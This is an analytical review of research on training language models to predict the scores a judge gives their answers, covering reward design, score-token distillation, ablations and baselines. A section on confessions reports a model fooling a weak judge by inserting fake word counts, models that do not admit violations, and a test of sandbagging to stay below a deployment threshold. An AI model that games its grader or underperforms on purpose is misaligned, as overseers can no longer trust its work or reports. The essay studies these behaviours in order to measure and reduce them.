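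$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \left(0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m\right)$$

where $s$ is the verifier's grade, $s'$ is the model's grade for its own proof, and $m$ is a score for the quality of its analysis. $R_{\text{format}}$ checks that the proof and analysis follow the required format.

The factor $m$ came from a problem with training the verifier. At first, Shao and colleagues rewarded the verifier only for matching the grades that mathematicians had given. But a verifier can correctly give a flawed proof a 0 while inventing the flaw, and it would still get the full reward. They therefore had experts score the verifier's analyses and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. It checks whether the stated flaws exist and whether they justify the grade. When they multiplied the verifier's reward by this score, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96,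 and its grades stayed as accurate as before. (The meta-verifier supplied both the training signal and this measurement, so part of the rise could reflect its own blind spots.)

They then applied the same check to the proof writer's self-analysis. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct grade with invented reasons gets no reward for self-assessment. The table shows the reward when the analysis fully passes the check.

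| Verifier's grade | Model grades itself 0 | Model grades itself 0.5 | Model grades itself 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |

A model that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it admits this and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. A proof with minor errors earns at least 0.38 whatever score the model gives it, and a complete proof earns at least 0.76, more than any lesser proof can earn. SEE doesn't guarantee that a better answer earns more, because a step up in quality adds little to the reward compared with agreement between the predicted and actual scores. A model earns 0.69 if its answer gets 5s and it predicts them exactly, but only 0.65 if its answer gets 6s and it predicts 8s.

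Weighting the proof more heavily also avoids the flaw in Fei and colleagues' equally weighted reward, which gives a model no reason to improve an answer that is less than 50% likely to be right. With the 0.76 and 0.24 weights, and only the grades 0 and 1 possible, the expected reward always rises with the chance of a correct proof.

But the third grade brings back the preference for predictability. A proof that is certain to get 0.5 earns a reward of 0.62. A proof that will get either 1 or 0 must be correct more than 62% of the time to earn more than that, even though its average grade is higher whenever it is correct more than 50% of the time. Like the bridge example, this is a calculation, not something Shao and colleagues observed. Their model can also reduce its uncertainty by checking and repairing a draft before committing to it. They say that finding and fixing as many flaws as possible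 is a good strategy under this reward.

Their results are consistent with that. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, they let the model revise each proof until it gave the proof a perfect score or had made eight attempts. Average grades rose substantially as they allowed more attempts. This suggests that the self-analyses contained usable information, although the grades came from the same verifier used in training. They don't report a run without the self-grading term, so its contribution is unknown.

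SEE doesn't require the model to give reasons for its predicted scores, so there is nothing comparable to check. A model that predicts a 4 because it detected a mistake gets the same reward as one that predicts a 4 because it usually does badly on software questions. Both predictions are equally useful for deciding whether to show an answer, but only the first is based on a specific mistake that the model could fix.

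### Multiplying the signal instead of adding a term

SEE and DeepSeekMath-V2 both add a reward for accurate self-assessment. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses it as a multiplier and applies it only to responses that are already better than average.

In Liu and colleagues' task, the model puts a confidence from 0 to 1 after each sentence. This number should match how consistently the model makes the same claim. If 60% of its other responses to the question agree with a sentence, the right confidence is 0.6, even if the sentence is false. They call this faithful calibration, and it is a different task from grade prediction.

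After each response, a separate prompt asks the model how well its stated confidences match its real ones, again from 0 to 1. The researchers compare this self-judgement, $F_{\text{pred}}$, with $F_{\text{gold}}$, the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.10 of the measured value:

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

If a response's faithfulness reward is above its group's average, the method multiplies the difference by $1 + Z$. If it is below average, the difference stays the same. The method does not change the parts of the reward for accuracy, format and ordinary calibration.

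Suppose three of a response's four sentences have a faithful confidence, so $F_{\text{gold}}$ is 0.75. A self-judgement of 0.75 doubles the response's advantage for faithfulness. A badly wrong self-judgement of 0.25 still multiplies it by 1.75. The 1 in the multiplier ensures that a good response keeps all of its original advantage even if its self-judgement is poor.

The paper's headline claim is an improvement of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning (RL). That figure comes from Qwen3-8B, which averaged 0.83 for faithfulness over ten datasets, compared with 0.51 after ordinary RL. But the model scored 0.54 before any training, so ordinary RL made it worse. Liu and colleagues also mention that models trained with ordinary RL often produced gibberish. Much of the 63% may therefore come from avoiding a failed training run. On Llama-3.1-8B, where ordinary RL worked, the score rose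 from 0.77 to 0.84.

These scores should be compared with a higher baseline than the 0.5 that Liu and colleagues give for a random or constant confidence. A model that always claims certainty would score 0.5, but one that always writes 0.5 would score about 0.75 on one-sentence answers, if their measured confidence covers the whole range. Ordinary RL's 0.77 on Llama is barely above 0.75. The model trained with the multiplier is similarly faithful at low, middle and high levels of measured confidence, so it isn't simply writing 0.5.

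The ablations, all on Llama-3.1-8B, show how much depends on the details.

| Version | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 31% |
| Ordinary RL | 0.77 | 40% |
| Full method | 0.84 | 41% |
| $Z$ uses the absolute error | 0.77 | 38% |
| $Z$ uses the error to the power ¾ | 0.62 | 38% |
| $Z$ uses the square root of the error | 0.74 | 42% |
| Subtract the group's average from $Z$ | 0.80 | 37% |
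| Also divide by the standard deviation | 0.71 | 29% |
| Multiply the whole advantage, not only the faithfulness part | 0.71 | 17% |
| Multiply below-average responses too | 0.69 | 19% |
| Multiply by $Z$ | 0.69 | 17% |
| Multiply by $2 + Z$ | 0.76 | 22% |
| Multiply by $4 + Z$ | 0.71 | 21% |
| Count a confidence as faithful within 0.05 | 0.74 | 28% |

Liu and colleagues read these results as support for their choices, although only one of the 11 variants beat ordinary RL on faithfulness and several cut accuracy by more than half. As the penalty for self-judgement errors increases, the score goes from 0.84 to 0.77, 0.62 and then 0.74, which looks more like noise between training runs than a real trend. The ablations also used the same ten datasets as the main results, so picking the best version probably overstates its performance. However, the chosen version also worked on Qwen and with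 three other training sets, where both models scored 0.80 or 0.81.

None of the variants tests whether the self-judgement matters. The multiplier is 1.91 when the self-judgement is off by 0.3 and 2 when it is exact, so most good responses get nearly the same boost. A run with a constant multiplier of 1.9 would show how much of the gain comes from giving good responses more weight.

It is also unclear whether the model learns to judge itself. The self-judgement comes from a separate prompt, and the multiplier applies to the response, so the training never directly reinforces the number the model gave. It reinforces responses that the model judged correctly, which again could favour responses that are easy to judge. $Z$ rose during training, but it would also rise if the model always answered 0.9 and its responses became more faithful. To show that the self-judgements improved, one would need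 to check whether they distinguish more faithful responses from less faithful ones.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding $Z$ to the reward, which is closer to what SEE does. They warn that a model could exploit this by stating bad confidences and then correctly predicting that they are bad. To prevent this, in some versions they gave the bonus only when the faithfulness reward was above a threshold. They did not specially select training examples for these runs.

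| Version | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0.80 | 41% |
| Added reward only, no faithfulness reward | 0.71 | 21% |
| Equal weights for both | 0.77 | 24% |
| Faithfulness weighted four times as heavily | 0.79 | 31% |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.85 | 0.83 | 22% |

The best of these versions beat the multiplier on faithfulness, but its accuracy was about half as high. Asking for the self-judgement inside the response, as SEE does, gave the same or lower faithfulness than asking separately. (The same comparison lists ordinary RL at 0.65. Its three reported figures are identical to those of an early run without the supervised warm-up that the other models had, so this may not be a fair baseline.)

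A multiplier that boosts only above-average responses would avoid giving poor answers a bonus for accurate low self-scores. But a model needs to learn to predict a 2 for answers like the Anki one, which deserved a 2, and this method would not reward it for doing so. SEE's added term does reward that prediction, although this means a bad answer with an accurate grade still earns something.

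## What does direct training on the judge's scores add?

In SEE's reinforcement learning phase, the false answer about the AK-47 would get a single reward. That reward would not separate the model's self-score for correctness, which was seven points too high, from its self-score for coherence, which was exactly right. Zhang and colleagues call this reward "a slow teacher". SEE's second phase, score-token distillation, trains the model directly on the judge's five scores.

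### One cycle

A cycle starts with ten steps of reinforcement learning. Each step samples eight responses to each of 16 prompts, so ten steps go once through the training set of 160 prompts and produce 1,280 rollouts. The prompts are the first 160 distinct ones in HelpSteer2's training data. GPT-5.4 scores every rollout that has a readable score block. The program stores these rollouts in a buffer with their self-scores and judge scores, and discards the rest.

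The program then selects up to 400 rollouts from the buffer. Most of the judge's scores are in the middle of the scale, so a random selection would contain few very good or very bad answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore sort the rollouts into 25 cells, one for each combination of the five attributes and five score ranges (0–1, 2–3, ..., 8–9). Each rollout belongs to five cells, one per attribute. For example, the AK-47 answer, with judge scores of 2, 1, 8, 4 and 4, would be in the 2–3 cell for helpfulness and the 0–1 cell for correctness. The program goes through the cells in random order, takes one unused rollout from each cell that still has any, and repeats this until it has 400.

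The program replaces the self-scores in each selected rollout with the judge's scores, so a block of 8, 8, 8, 2, 2 becomes 2, 1, 8, 4, 4. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the 400 examples once. The input includes the prompt and the model's own answer, but the loss is computed only on the five score digits. The next cycle starts from the updated model, and training runs for 15 cycles.

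### What the five digits teach

For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, with judge scores $j_1$ to $j_5$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{a=1}^{5}\log \pi_\theta\left(j_a \mid x, y, j_1, \dots, j_{a-1}\right)$$

which is small when the model gives each of the judge's digits a high probability.

Direct training on the judge's scores can teach the model to predict scores that it almost never writes. Suppose the judge gives an answer a 2 for correctness, but the model predicts an 8 in all eight rollouts. GRPO then has no 2 to compare with the 8s, whereas distillation raises the probability of a 2 even if the model never sampled it. Wang, Luo and colleagues blamed the same problem with sampling for the error that remained in stated confidence after RLCR.

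The loss also trains the model to predict the probability of each score rather than a single best guess. Suppose the judge gives an 8 to 60% of similar answers and a 4 to the rest. The loss is lowest when the model assigns 60% probability to the 8 and 40% to the 4, whereas the agreement term is highest when the model always writes 8. Log loss would encourage deliberately wrong answers in RLCR, but it doesn't here because the answers are already written and the loss doesn't reward one over another.

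The formula has a complication that Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. During training, the model predicts each digit with the judge's earlier digits already in the block. Helpfulness comes first and correctness second, and the two usually get similar scores, so the model can predict correctness quite well from the judge's helpfulness score. In use, it has only its own helpfulness score, so an error in the first digit is likely to carry over to the second.

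The balanced selection also distorts the frequencies the model learns. Suppose that, among answers the model can't tell apart, 90% get a 7 and 10% get a 2. If the program picks the 2s four times as often as the 7s, they make up 31% of the training examples, and the model learns to give a 2 about three times the probability it should. LaSeR's reweighting of right and wrong solutions has a similar effect. Some distortion may be harmless or even useful in a model that starts out overconfident, but the digit probabilities after distillation shouldn't be read as calibrated.

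### Why the phases alternate

Reinforcement learning changes the model's answers, so what the model has learned about their grades goes out of date. For example, the model's first answer about Anki got a 2 for helpfulness, and its later answer got a 5. A model trained only on grades for its early answers might keep predicting 2s. SEE avoids this by collecting new answers in every cycle.

Some evidence for this comes from tasks with known answers. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B to solve maths problems and state its confidence. When the confidence training used responses that didn't come from the current model, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.128 to 0.223, and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3%.

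That supports using fresh answers, but it doesn't show that 15 rounds are necessary. One could run all 150 steps of reinforcement learning first, then collect answers from the finished model and distil once. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a run.

### Results for the two models

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3-8B-Base with the same recipe. Their baseline, Adapted RLCR, is SEE's reinforcement learning phase run alone on about 5,000 prompts, and despite its name it contains no Brier score. They tested all the models on HelpSteer2's validation prompts and on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, three collections of open-ended requests. The table gives the agreement scores.

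| | Qwen: base | Adapted RLCR | SEE | Llama: base | Adapted RLCR | SEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.731 | 0.501 | 0.597 | 0.749 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.746 | 0.580 | 0.629 | 0.682 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.609 | 0.380 | 0.384 | 0.511 |
| WildBench | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 | 0.369 | 0.417 | 0.531 |

SEE comes first in every row. For Qwen, the average gap between self-scores and judge scores shrank by 0.25 to 0.66 points, depending on the benchmark. The remaining gap is large. An agreement score of 0.609 means the self-scores are off by about two points or more on average.

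The Llama results are the stronger evidence for distillation. On Arena-Hard, reinforcement learning alone barely changed Llama's agreement score (0.380 to 0.384), while SEE raised it to 0.511.

The effect on answer quality differs between the models. Llama's average quality on WildBench rose from 0.328 to 0.405, but Adapted RLCR reached 0.393, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Qwen's quality rose from 0.644 to 0.704 on HelpSteer2, about half a point on the judge's scale. On the other three benchmarks it rose by only 0.004 to 0.007, or about a twentieth of a point. But when GPT-5.4 compared pairs of answers directly, SEE's win rate against the base model was 59% on AlpacaEval and 58% on WildBench, with ties counting as half. Direct comparison may detect small differences that whole-number grades miss, or it may reflect something the three quality attributes don't cover.

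The baseline used 48 prompts per step and SEE used 16, so Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen with SEE at 48.

| | Agreement: Adapted RLCR | SEE, same batch size | Quality: Adapted RLCR | SEE, same batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.675 | 0.722 | 0.662 | 0.701 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.716 | 0.741 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.547 | 0.591 | 0.569 | 0.577 |
| WildBench | 0.541 | 0.587 | 0.561 | 0.561 |

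SEE keeps a lead of 0.025 to 0.047 in agreement. Its lead in quality disappears on AlpacaEval and WildBench. However, when each method is compared directly with the base model, SEE still has a higher win rate than Adapted RLCR on both benchmarks and on Arena-Hard.

### How much the comparison can bear

Each condition was trained only once, so the variation between random seeds is unknown. Changing the batch size lowered SEE's agreement score on WildBench by 0.022, which gives a rough idea of how much scores can change for other reasons. SEE's lead over Adapted RLCR is larger than 0.022 in every comparison, but only slightly larger on AlpacaEval. The four benchmarks also share a training run, so the consistent ordering across eight rows amounts to one replication, on a second model.

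Zhang and colleagues test the models with the same formula they use as the training reward. This allows a fair comparison between SEE and Adapted RLCR, which both train on it, but gives both an advantage over the base model. A higher agreement score also doesn't show what a model learned, because a model can raise its score by learning which grades the judge usually gives.

They plot agreement against the judge's score and find that the base model does worse at the extremes, while SEE does well across the whole range. A model that wrote the same digit for everything couldn't do that. But a model that always gave high scores for coherence and low scores for complexity might do fairly well at both ends, since coherence supplies many of the high judge scores and complexity many of the low ones. Plotting the curve separately for each attribute would show whether SEE does more than this.

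The averages also cover only responses with a readable score block, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many responses that leaves out. If the base model tends to fail to write a readable block on difficult prompts, its averages would cover easier prompts than SEE's, and SEE's improvement would look smaller than it is. Random failures wouldn't affect the averages, but users would still get no self-scores for some answers.

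### Three ways to count the data

SEE uses 160 training prompts, about 31 times fewer than the baseline's 5,000, but the model sees each prompt 15 times and writes eight answers each time.

| | SEE | Adapted RLCR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 160 | about 5,000 | 31 |
| Prompt passes | 2,400 | about 10,000 | 4 |
| Rollouts | 19,200 | about 80,000 | 4 |

The last row follows from running 15 cycles of 10 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt. Every rollout except the malformed ones needs a call to GPT-5.4, so SEE uses up to 19,200 graded answers, nearly as many as the 21,362 in HelpSteer2. Distillation adds up to 6,000 supervised examples, but these come from the buffer and need no further grading. SEE therefore cuts the cost of judge calls about fourfold compared with the baseline.

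Zhang and colleagues also report a 12-fold difference in prompt passes between SEE and the baseline, Adapted RLCR. SEE reached the baseline's final scores after about 800 passes, or five cycles, while the baseline's full run took 10,000. This compares the point where SEE first reached those scores with the end of the baseline's run. If Adapted RLCR had stopped improving halfway through, it would have needed only about six times as many passes as SEE.

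A more direct test of distillation would run reinforcement learning alone on the same 160 prompts for the same 150 steps. The batch-matched run isn't that test, because the baseline still has its 5,000 prompts. At 48 prompts per step, the full 15 cycles would also take 7,200 passes instead of 2,400, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they shortened the run.

### Distillation by itself

In one ablation, Zhang and colleagues sampled and graded rollouts as usual but skipped the reinforcement learning updates, so only distillation changed the model. The table gives the results for Qwen.

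| | Agreement: base | Distillation only | SEE | Quality: base | Distillation only | SEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.644 | 0.642 | 0.704 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.788 | 0.711 | 0.792 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.517 | 0.606 | 0.609 | 0.568 | 0.472 | 0.575 |
| WildBench | 0.504 | 0.601 | 0.609 | 0.560 | 0.464 | 0.567 |

Distillation alone gives more than 90% of SEE's improvement in agreement on Arena-Hard and WildBench, about 65% on HelpSteer2, and only 25% on AlpacaEval. It beats Adapted RLCR on three of the four benchmarks and is within 0.003 of it on AlpacaEval, with a fraction of the data. Training on five digits per answer seems to teach a model to predict the judge far more effectively than training on one reward.

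But the answers seem to get worse. Their quality stays level on HelpSteer2 and falls by 0.08 to 0.10 on the other benchmarks, which is nearly a full point on the judge's scale. This drop seems to conflict with a literal reading of Zhang and colleagues' statement that distillation leaves the answer untouched. Masking restricts the loss to the score digits, so the model isn't trained to imitate any answer. But the same weights produce the digits and the answer, so an update that changes the digits can also change the answer.

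A separate experiment shows this kind of side effect more clearly. In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) trained four reasoning models to predict their own confidence partway through a maths problem. They interrupted each model's reasoning, had the model give its current answer, and calculated a confidence from the probabilities of that answer's tokens. They trained the model to state this number as a percentage, with the loss computed only on the percentage. The training did not reward shorter reasoning.

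After training, the models reasoned more briefly even when nobody asked for a confidence. Averaged over five benchmarks, they generated 10% to 19% fewer tokens, and their average accuracy changed by about one point or less. When Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the confidence labels between examples, the effect disappeared in one model and reversed slightly in another. So learning to predict confidence changed how the models reached their answers, and the change depended on the labels being correct. The side effect was useful in this case, so training the same weights for both tasks doesn't have to harm the model.

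It is unclear how much distillation damaged Qwen. The distilled model's win-rate against the base model was only slightly below even, at 49.5% on AlpacaEval, 47.0% on Arena-Hard and 47.3% on WildBench. It is odd that a quality loss of 0.096 on WildBench should put the win-rate less than three points below even when SEE's gain of 0.007 puts it eight points above. Part of the explanation might be that quality is averaged only over well-formed responses. If distillation made the model better at producing a readable block after difficult prompts, its average would include answers that the base model's average leaves out, and quality would appear to fall even if no answer had changed. Comparing quality on the prompts where both models produced a readable block would show how much of the drop is real.

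The drop in quality doesn't appear in the full method, even though training ends with a round of distillation. The reinforcement learning in each cycle seems to make up for any quality lost in distillation.

Two other ablations test details of the distillation phase. In one, computing the loss on the whole response instead of only the digits lowered WildBench quality from 0.567 to 0.499 and agreement from 0.609 to 0.579. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that training on whole responses would push the answers towards whatever the judge favoured. A simpler reason may be that their selection method deliberately includes many low-scoring answers, which are useful examples of what earns a 2 but bad ones to imitate. Masking the rest of the response is therefore necessary with this selection method, even though the mask can't completely isolate the answer from the training.

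Replacing the balanced selection with a random one lowered agreement by 0.009 on Arena-Hard and by 0.020 to 0.024 elsewhere. Quality fell by 0.016 on HelpSteer2 and changed little elsewhere. Changing the batch size made about as large a difference, and each setting was run only once, so it is unclear whether balancing the scores helps.

SEE lacks an ablation that removes the agreement term from its reward. Distillation already teaches the model to predict the judge's scores, so reinforcement learning could perhaps be used mainly to improve answer quality. Dropping the term would also remove the direct incentive to write answers whose scores are easy to predict.

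### Separate rewards for the answer and the number

Ma and colleagues make a similar separation within reinforcement learning. They calculate two sets of advantages for each group of eight responses. The advantage for the reasoning and the answer depends only on whether the answer is right. The advantage for the stated confidence depends on how far that confidence is from a target that combines the group's success rate with the response's own result.

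They argue that a single reward sets the two aims against each other. Suppose a model is overconfident, but its more confident responses are right more often. Making right responses more likely then also raises its average confidence, and reducing that confidence makes some right responses less likely. (Their proof holds the accuracy that the confidence should match fixed. In practice, better answers also narrow the gap.)

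Averaged over five maths benchmarks, Ma and colleagues' method had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. When the two objectives were not separated, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. Ma and colleagues take this as proof that the objectives interfere. But RLCR also uses a single reward and had an ECE of 0.139 in the same experiments, so a combined reward can evidently produce decent calibration. Separation has a clearer advantage in accuracy, since RLCR reached only 56.5%.

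SEE could easily use the same split, with quality determining the update for the answer and agreement determining the update for the score block. In the bridge example, a vague answer received a higher reward than a better but less predictable one because the reward combined quality and agreement. Separating them would remove that advantage. Training the score block could still affect the answers indirectly, because the same weights produce both.

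### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tries the separation on a much larger model, a version of GPT-5 Thinking, with a report in words instead of numbers. A system message asks for this report, called a confession, which the model writes after its answer. The model lists the instructions and other objectives that its answer should have met, analyses whether it met each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

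A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a task and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets another for the admission. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained confessions 25% of the time, on different examples from those used for the tasks. The newsletter warns that using confessions to punish bad behaviour could select for models that hide it.

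OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as cheating or inventing facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As worded, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, if the model had broken an instruction in half the cases, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

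Another experiment deliberately used a weak judge, which was bad at counting, for both rewards. The model had to write sentences that alternated between exactly 12 and 18 words. It learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its real length. Its confessions still became more accurate during training, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing how hard each reward is to earn. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so that tricking the grader earns more reward on average. The model might also have a 50% chance of getting away with a false confession. But if it confesses honestly, it can easily show how it cheated, and the grader can easily check. If an honest confession convinces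 the grader more than half the time, it earns more reward on average than a false one.

Their follow-up compared confessions before and after training, using a newer training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to say that it had failed a specific objective as a result. Results seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging (deliberately doing badly, here to stay below a score that would prevent the model's deployment). In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

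The argument that honesty is easy doesn't carry over well to self-scores. A model that has knowingly cheated already has the evidence it needs to confess, but a model that has written a mediocre answer in good faith still has to predict whether the judge will give it a 4 or a 6. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. The claim that the AK-47 is a bullpup looks like a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

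Confessions also come from the same weights as the answers. Barak and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, because the model can draw on internal information from when it wrote the answer, including reasoning it never put into words. They had not yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's.

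## Was the ability there before training?

Zhang and colleagues argue that Qwen3-4B-Base could largely predict its grades before SEE, and that training drew out this ability rather than creating it. With a few examples in its prompt, the untrained model had an agreement score of 0.632 on HelpSteer2 and between 0.50 and 0.70 on the other three benchmarks. They say these scores are well above random guessing. Training on only 160 prompts then improved the predictions, which would be surprising if the model had to learn the skill from nothing.

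The agreement score mixes two abilities, and this claim could refer to either. A base model might well learn to tell a good answer from a bad one in pretraining, but it is very unlikely to have learned in advance which numbers GPT-5.4 tends to give under these particular instructions.

### The wider case for elicitation

Zhang and colleagues draw on a broader view that pretraining gives a model its abilities and later training mostly selects among them. The best-known version comes from LIMA, a 2023 project in which Zhou and colleagues got most of the benefit of large-scale instruction training from about a thousand examples. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Zhou's group proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. Critics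 reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with a lot more training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument about reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They let base models and their trained versions attempt each problem many times, and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Training had made right answers more frequent without enabling the models to solve new problems.

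This supports the claim about SEE less than it might seem to. A correct solution to a hard maths problem is rare, so finding one among 128 attempts is evidence that the model can solve the problem. But there are only ten possible self-scores, so 50 random digits will almost certainly include the judge's score. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, can give a model reasoning patterns it didn't have. SEE's second phase is a form of distillation, and it produced most of the gain in agreement on Arena-Hard and WildBench by itself.

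Later work has weakened the claim about reinforcement learning too. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for maths problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these, ran ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the process three times. On average across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

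The three rounds used about 60 worked solutions, so a small training set doesn't show that an ability was already there. But a model that fails a problem 256 times might still solve it on the thousandth attempt, so the result doesn't prove that the ability was new either. *Composition-RL* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence. Models trained on problems that chained two questions together did much better on chains of three. The smallest model scored 69%, compared with 40% after training on single questions.

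*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised training and reinforcement learning can each either amplify existing behaviour or add to it, so the type of training doesn't determine which happened. Whether SEE draws out an existing ability therefore depends on what the model could do before SEE training.

### How well does random guessing do?

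Zhang and colleagues don't give an agreement score for random guessing. It depends on the judge, because a random digit tends to land closer to a middling grade than to an extreme one. If the judge gives a 5 on every attribute, five independent random digits miss by 2.5 points on average, and the expected agreement score is

$$\left(1-\frac{2.5}{9}\right)^2 + \frac{2.25/5}{81} \approx 0.53$$

where 2.25 is the variance of a single gap. If the judge gives a 7 throughout, the expected score is 0.44, and if it gives a 9, 0.27.

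Qwen's 0.632 on HelpSteer2 and 0.702 on AlpacaEval beat all of these. Its 0.517 on Arena-Hard and 0.504 on WildBench are harder to interpret. On WildBench, the judge's average over the three quality attributes was about 5 points. If the judge typically gave a 7 for coherence and a 4 for everything else, which fits that average, random guessing would score 0.51, slightly more than the model did. If the judge's scores were more extreme, random guessing would do worse and the model would beat it. Zhang and colleagues don't report the distribution of the judge's scores, which is needed to settle this.

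Llama-3-8B-Base did worse before training, with 0.380 on Arena-Hard and 0.369 on WildBench. Random guessing would score that low only if the judge's scores were typically about as extreme as 1 or 8, so the untrained Llama may have done worse than chance. Yet the same training method raised its agreement by more than Qwen's on all four benchmarks, so low agreement before training evidently doesn't mean training will achieve little. Low agreement also doesn't rule out a hidden ability, since Llama could have ranked its answers well while predicting scores that were far too high.

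### What would a constant predictor earn?

A model can beat random digits just by predicting typical grades. In the ratings that Wang and colleagues collected for HelpSteer2, the averages for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity round to 6, 6, 7, 3 and 4 when doubled to fit the 0–9 scale. A model that wrote those five numbers after every answer would have an agreement score of at least 0.63 with the human ratings, whatever their distribution. If the ratings followed a bell curve, it would score about 0.70.

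These figures are estimates because they use human ratings of other models' answers in place of GPT-5.4's scores for Qwen's answers. If GPT-5.4's scores were a fifth more spread out than those ratings, the bell-curve figure would fall to about 0.65.

Zhang and colleagues also count how often the judge's digit is among the model's five most probable digits, but this measure has the same weakness. On HelpSteer2, the untrained model's top five included the judge's digit 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five digits picked at random. But always guessing the five most common scores would also beat 50%, unless all ten scores were equally common. Under the same bell-curve assumption, choosing five neighbouring scores in advance for each attribute would cover about 82% of the ratings.

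The true figure could be higher still, because the doubled human ratings are all even. Naming 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 every time would include all of them. GPT-5.4 can give odd scores, but nine of its ten scores for the untrained model's answers about the AK-47 and Anki are even.

| On HelpSteer2 | Agreement score | Judge's score in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | at most 0.53 | 50% |
| Constant predictor (estimate) | 0.63 to 0.70 | 82% |
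| Untrained Qwen | 0.632 | 77% |
| Adapted RLCR | 0.675 | 80% |
| SEE | 0.731 | 88% |

On these estimates, the untrained model does no better than a rule that doesn't use the answer. SEE does somewhat better, though its agreement could be as little as 0.03 higher than the rule's.

### What training could be teaching instead

Alternatively, training may mainly teach a model the judge's usual scores and how the judge uses the scale. This would also explain why a small number of prompts is enough, since five typical scores are easy to learn and SEE used up to 19,200 graded answers for training.

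One of Zhang and colleagues' results fits this explanation well. On Arena-Hard and WildBench, SEE improved agreement on all five attributes, especially where the untrained model had been furthest off. Correcting each attribute's average could have the same effect without any assessment of the answers.

SEE agrees well with the judge at both ends of the scale, which is better evidence for the other side, but the published plot combines the attributes. The constant predictor above would be within two points of a score of 9 for coherence and a score of 1 for complexity, so it could also look reasonably accurate at both ends.

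The two published cases also suggest that the model learns more from SEE than which scores are typical. The next table shows how far, on average, the model's own predictions and the constant predictions 6, 6, 7, 3 and 4 were from the judge's scores.

| Answer | Model's self-scores | Constant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| AK-47, before training | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Anki, before training | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| AK-47, after SEE | 0.8 | 1.4 |
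| Anki, after SEE | 0.8 | 1.4 |

On each model's two answers, the constant predictor is more accurate than the untrained model and less accurate than the trained one. The trained model predicted an 8 for helpfulness and a 2 for verbosity for its short, correct answer about the AK-47, and a 5 and a 6 for its long, mediocre answer about Anki. It had clearly learned to vary its scores in sensible directions. But four answers are very little evidence, and the researchers picked them, choosing the untrained model's two to illustrate overconfidence.

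If this pattern held in general, it would count against both simple accounts, because the untrained model would show no sign of assessing its answers and the trained one would be doing more than repeating the judge's averages. The untrained model might still have had an ability that its written scores didn't reflect, but showing that would require evidence other than its agreement score.

### Tests that would separate the accounts

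The easiest test is to fit a constant predictor to the judge's scores on the training rollouts and report its agreement score on each benchmark next to SEE's. This would replace the estimates above with measured ones.

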